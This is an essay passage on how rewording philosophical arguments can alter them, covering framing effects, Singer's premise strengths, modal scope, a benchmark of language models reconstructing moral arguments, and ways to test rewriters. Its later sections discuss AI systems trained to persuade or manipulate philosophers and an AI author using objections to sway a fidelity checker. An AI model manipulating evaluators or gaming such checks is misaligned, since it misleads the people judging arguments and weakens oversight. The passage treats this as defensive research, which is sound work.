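The experimental philosopher Joshua Knobe thinks framing effects don't necessarily mean people's judgments are unstable. In *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real* (2025), he describes three steady intuitions he has about the disease problem: the certain option is right in the first version, the gamble is right in the second, and the two versions can't have different answers. If he is right, no neutral wording will reveal what a philosopher really thinks about the problem, because the philosopher's intuitions conflict. Presenting both versions would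 at least make the conflict visible.

All of these experiments asked for verdicts on short cases, and philosophers may be better at judging arguments. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a 1991 study by Deanna Kuhn in which philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments and evidence much more skilfully than schoolteachers. But many philosophical arguments use a verdict on a case as a premise, so a grader swayed by the wording of the case will misjudge the argument too.

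Describing a case more neutrally can also remove a detail the argument needs. "Someone kills one person and saves five" is true of both Push and Switch, but it leaves out that in Push the death is the means of saving the five. An argument for the doctrine of double effect depends on that detail.

### Two principles about giving

Changing a couple of words in a principle can do as much damage. In the 1972 essay *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, the philosopher Peter Singer argued that people in rich countries ought to give far more to relieve suffering abroad. His main premise comes in two forms:

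- **Strong:** if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything "of comparable moral importance", we ought to do it.
- **Moderate:** if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything "morally significant", we ought to do it.

Singer thought the strong form was correct. He also offered the moderate one because it is harder to reject and would still require large changes in how people live.

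In an invented example, every $5,000 that Maya gives prevents one child's death. In each row, she has already made the gifts listed in the rows above.

| Gift | What it costs her | Does the moderate form require it? | Does the strong form require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $5,000 | Restaurant meals | Yes | Yes |
| Second $5,000 | A holiday abroad | Yes | Yes |
| Third $5,000 | Her son's music lessons | No | Yes |
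| Fourth $5,000 | Retiring at 65 instead of 67 | No | Yes |
| Fifth $5,000 | Medicine that keeps her son alive | No | No |

Every gift prevents something bad, so each form requires it unless the sacrifice reaches that form's threshold. Suppose that restaurant meals and holidays have no moral significance but a child's music lessons have some. The moderate form then requires only two gifts, or $10,000. The strong form requires four, or $20,000, because the lessons and the earlier retirement matter much less than a child's life. It doesn't require a fifth because Maya would be exchanging one child's life for another's.

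Someone who thinks holidays are morally significant would get a lower figure for the moderate form. But the strong form can never require less than the moderate one, because anything comparable in importance to a child's life is also morally significant. The strong form therefore entails the moderate form, but not vice versa.

If an author uses the strong form to conclude that Maya should give $20,000, a rewriter might replace "of comparable moral importance" with "morally significant" because the original phrase seems cumbersome. The premise becomes easier to accept, but it no longer supports the conclusion. The opposite change would leave an author who asked for only $10,000 with a much more demanding premise than the argument needs. "Without giving up anything important" is a natural plain-English version of either form, so readers would interpret it differently.

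The word "anything" can also be read in two ways. The table compares each gift with the sacrifice it requires, but someone could add the sacrifices together. Two sacrifices that are trivial separately might be significant together, and then the moderate form would stop at $5,000. A rewriter who writes "any single sacrifice" or "any overall sacrifice" chooses one reading for the author.

### Where "necessarily" belongs

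Philosophers also argue about what *must* be true, and an ordinary English sentence can hide which part of it "must" applies to. In modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity, a box stands for "necessarily", and its position matters:

$$\Box(P \rightarrow Q) \qquad \text{is different from} \qquad P \rightarrow \Box Q$$

The left-hand formula means "necessarily, if P then Q", so Q is true in every possible situation where P is true. The right-hand formula means "if P, then necessarily Q", so if P is actually true, Q is true in every possible situation.

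"If Mira knows that Tom will resign, he must resign" has two readings. It can mean that Mira can't know Tom will resign if he is going to stay, which is true because nobody can know something false. It can also mean that if Mira does know, Tom couldn't possibly have stayed, which is a much stronger claim.

Suppose that there are only two possible situations:

| Situation | Mira knows that Tom will resign | Tom resigns |
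|---|---|---|
| The actual one | Yes | Yes |
| The alternative | No | No |

Tom resigns in every situation where Mira knows he will, so the left-hand formula is true. The right-hand formula is false because Mira knows in the actual situation that Tom will resign, but he stays in the alternative one.

Now consider an argument that Tom isn't free:

1. If Mira knows that Tom will resign, he must resign.
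2. Mira knows that Tom will resign.
3. Therefore, Tom must resign.

The conclusion follows if the first premise is given the right-hand reading, but that reading makes the premise doubtful. The premise is true on the left-hand reading, but then it follows only that Tom *will* resign. The argument seems good to someone who accepts the premise on the left-hand reading and draws the conclusion from the right-hand one.

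A rewriter could easily remove an ambiguity without noticing it. For example, "If Mira knows that Tom will leave, he must leave" has two readings. Rewording it as "It is impossible for Mira to know that Tom will leave and for Tom to stay" exposes a gap in the reasoning, because it doesn't follow that Tom has no alternative. Rewording it as "If Mira knows that Tom will leave, he has no alternative" closes the gap with a doubtful premise. Neither version entails the other, but a fidelity check might pass both because the original sentence can mean either.

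The author may also have had a better argument in mind. Suppose that the first premise says Mira *already* knew yesterday, and that "necessarily" means that nobody can now do anything about it. Then the author could argue that nobody can change what Mira knew, and the argument becomes

$$\Box(P \rightarrow Q),\quad \Box P \quad\therefore\quad \Box Q$$

This argument is valid. Philosophers dispute whether past knowledge of the future is beyond anyone's control in the required sense, but that is a serious dispute, unrelated to misplacing a "must". A rewriter who cut "already" as padding would turn the argument into a beginner's mistake. The safest course is to leave an ambiguous "must" where the author put it, keep any words about time, and let the evaluator interpret the argument.

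### Can models restate a moral argument?

To avoid such mistakes, a rewriter has to recognise the premises and the conclusion they support. *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on a related skill. The model Qwen3.7-Max extracted arguments from *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* articles on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, and restated them with explicit premises and conclusions. Experts reviewed them and kept about two thirds.

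The twelve models then received a passage with either the premises, from which they had to supply the conclusion, or the conclusion, for which they had to supply the premises. Another model judged which of their claims matched the reference answer. The score, called F1, combines precision (the share of the model's claims that match) with recall (the share of the reference claims that the model found):

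$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If a model lists four possible conclusions and one is right, its precision is 0.25 and its recall is 1, so its score is 0.40.

The twelve models' average scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.51, and they scored about 0.08 higher at finding premises than at finding conclusions. These scores seem low, but Kierans and colleagues read the reasoning traces of one model, Claude Opus 4.5, and concluded that models were losing points for the form of their answers. Some listed several conclusions when the reference had one. Others split a reference claim such as "deception and breaking promises are wrong" into two correct halves and got no credit, because the judge compared each half separately with the whole claim.

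Kierans and colleagues therefore ran follow-up tests on five models:

| Change to the task | Result |
|---|---|
| Say how many premises to give | Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 0.51 to 0.66, and DeepSeek V4 Pro from 0.52 to 0.68 |
| Ask for only one conclusion | GPT-5.1 reached 0.67, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to 0.20 |
| Remove the passage and leave the premises | Little harm to most models, and gains of 0.13 to 0.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro |
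| Explain what counts as an argument's conclusion | Gains of about 0.07 to 0.11 for three models when the prompt also named the theory |

Kierans and colleagues conclude that much of the original shortfall came from the format and framing of the task. When they told every model how it would be graded and how many premises to find, the average score rose from 0.51 to 0.58. Nobody knows what a good score would be, because no human experts have taken the test. The judge agreed only moderately with a human rater, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

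The scores are weak evidence of how well a model rewords arguments. A model with a low score might still reword well, because a rewriter usually has the premises and conclusion on the page and doesn't need to reconstruct them. A high score wouldn't establish that a model preserves fine distinctions. If the judge accepted "morally significant" as a match for "of comparable moral importance", a model could get full marks even though that change halves the amount Maya ought to give.

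The reviewers rejected about a third of Qwen's restated arguments, some for unfaithful paraphrase, but Kierans and colleagues don't say how many for that reason. Models also sometimes gave a more general conclusion than the reference argument did. In a rewording, this would be semantic drift, and it resembles the broadening that Peters and Chin-Yee found in scientific summaries.

Worryingly, the models hardly needed the passage. Kierans and colleagues think the models had already learned these arguments, which are standard. A rewriter that recognises a famous argument might reproduce the textbook version instead of the one it was given. Philosophers often write small variations on famous arguments, and the variation is usually the point of the paper.

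Researchers could test for this by giving a model Singer's argument with one phrase changed, such as "of *greater* moral importance" in place of "of comparable moral importance". On that version, Maya would even have to give up her son's medicine, since his life is not more important than the other child's. If the model changes the phrase back to "comparable" when it rewords the argument, it is relying on its memory of the original. The same test on an unknown argument would show whether the model simply tends to get qualifiers wrong.

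### Testing a defence without known answers

A rewriter that never changed a premise might still fail to protect evaluators, and in philosophy the failure would be hard to discover. The computer engineer Wei Dai raised this problem in a comment on *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation* (2023), by the AI researcher Tom Davidson. Davidson proposes training one AI to convince people of statements known to be true or false. Another AI would identify the manipulative techniques the first one used, and simpler systems would learn to detect them.

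Dai asked whether this would work on philosophical topics. Philosophy has no list of statements whose truth everyone is sure of, and no clear account of which arguments are good and which are manipulative. Some deceptive tactics may be specific to philosophy, so training on other subjects wouldn't uncover them.

The same objection applies to rewording. If a developer adjusted a rewriter until it helped people solve detective stories and quizzes, that success would give little assurance that it can handle a philosophical argument like the one about Mira and Tom, because the answer to a geography question would hardly ever depend on where "necessarily" belongs.

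The researcher Lukas Finnveden replied that one of the few promising ways for AIs to do better than imitating human philosophers is to learn habits of reasoning on questions with checkable answers and apply them to philosophy. He added that people probably gained their ability to do philosophy in a similar way, since evolution selected for practical success and this made humans much better at philosophy than chimpanzees. Dai agreed that transfer could help but thought philosophical reasoning might partly involve a different kind of thinking, which these methods would miss.

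Finnveden's evolutionary example makes some transfer plausible. It is weaker evidence that transfer would be enough against a system trained to persuade, because nothing was searching for weaknesses in our ancestors' philosophical reasoning. Rewording has one advantage over Davidson's detectors, because a rewriter can replace a manipulative phrase without identifying the trick. This doesn't help when the trick is in the premises or the choice of example.

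### Planted fallacies, authors and proofs

Experimenters can tell that a philosophical argument is invalid without knowing whether its conclusion is true. So in philosophy too, they could measure how well readers discriminate between valid arguments and copies with a planted flaw, such as a misplaced "necessarily".

The rewriter might repair some of the planted flaws, which complicates the scoring. Suppose philosophers catch 50 of 100 flaws in the original wording. The rewriter then accidentally repairs 20 of the arguments, and the philosophers accept all 20 and catch 45 of the 80 remaining flaws. They now accept 55 arguments instead of 50, so the rewording seems to have made them worse at catching flaws. But they caught 56% of the flaws that remained, up from 50%. The experimenters should therefore report repairs separately and check which flaws the rewriter repaired. If those were the obvious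 ones, the remaining 80 would be harder to catch.

A test that plants flaws in arguments can include only flaws that someone already knows how to make, so it would leave out any new way an AI discovered to mislead philosophers. If rewording succeeded on this test, that would show that it helps against familiar mistakes, which would still be worth knowing.

Only an author can confirm which of two readings they meant. Singer, for example, could say whether "anything important" captures his principle. But authors also want to look good. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, people usually left the model's version of their opinion unedited, although it tended to make them seem more confident. A philosopher might likewise approve a rewording that quietly fixes a weak premise.

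An experimenter could test how reliable an author's approval is by altering a qualifier in half of the rewordings and counting how many of the alterations the author notices. This check wouldn't suit an AI author trained to persuade, which could use its objections to restore favourable wording. A developer could limit such an author to pointing out a specific passage that the rewording had changed, and let the fidelity checker decide.

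For a few questions, a formal proof would make wording much less important. Philosophers have proved, for example, that no ranking of possible populations can meet certain short lists of attractive conditions. A computer can check every step of such a proof, however well or badly the surrounding text is written. It would reject the inference from □(P → Q) and P to □Q, but accept it if the second premise were □P.

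A proof helps less in most philosophical disputes, because they are about whether to accept the premises. The step from Singer's principle to Maya's next gift is valid in both the strong and moderate forms, so a computer would approve it whether the symbol for her sacrifice meant "comparable" or "significant". The computer could show that the third and fourth gifts don't follow from the moderate form, but not whether anyone should accept the strong one. Someone also has to translate the English into symbols, which for "he must resign" requires deciding where the box goes.
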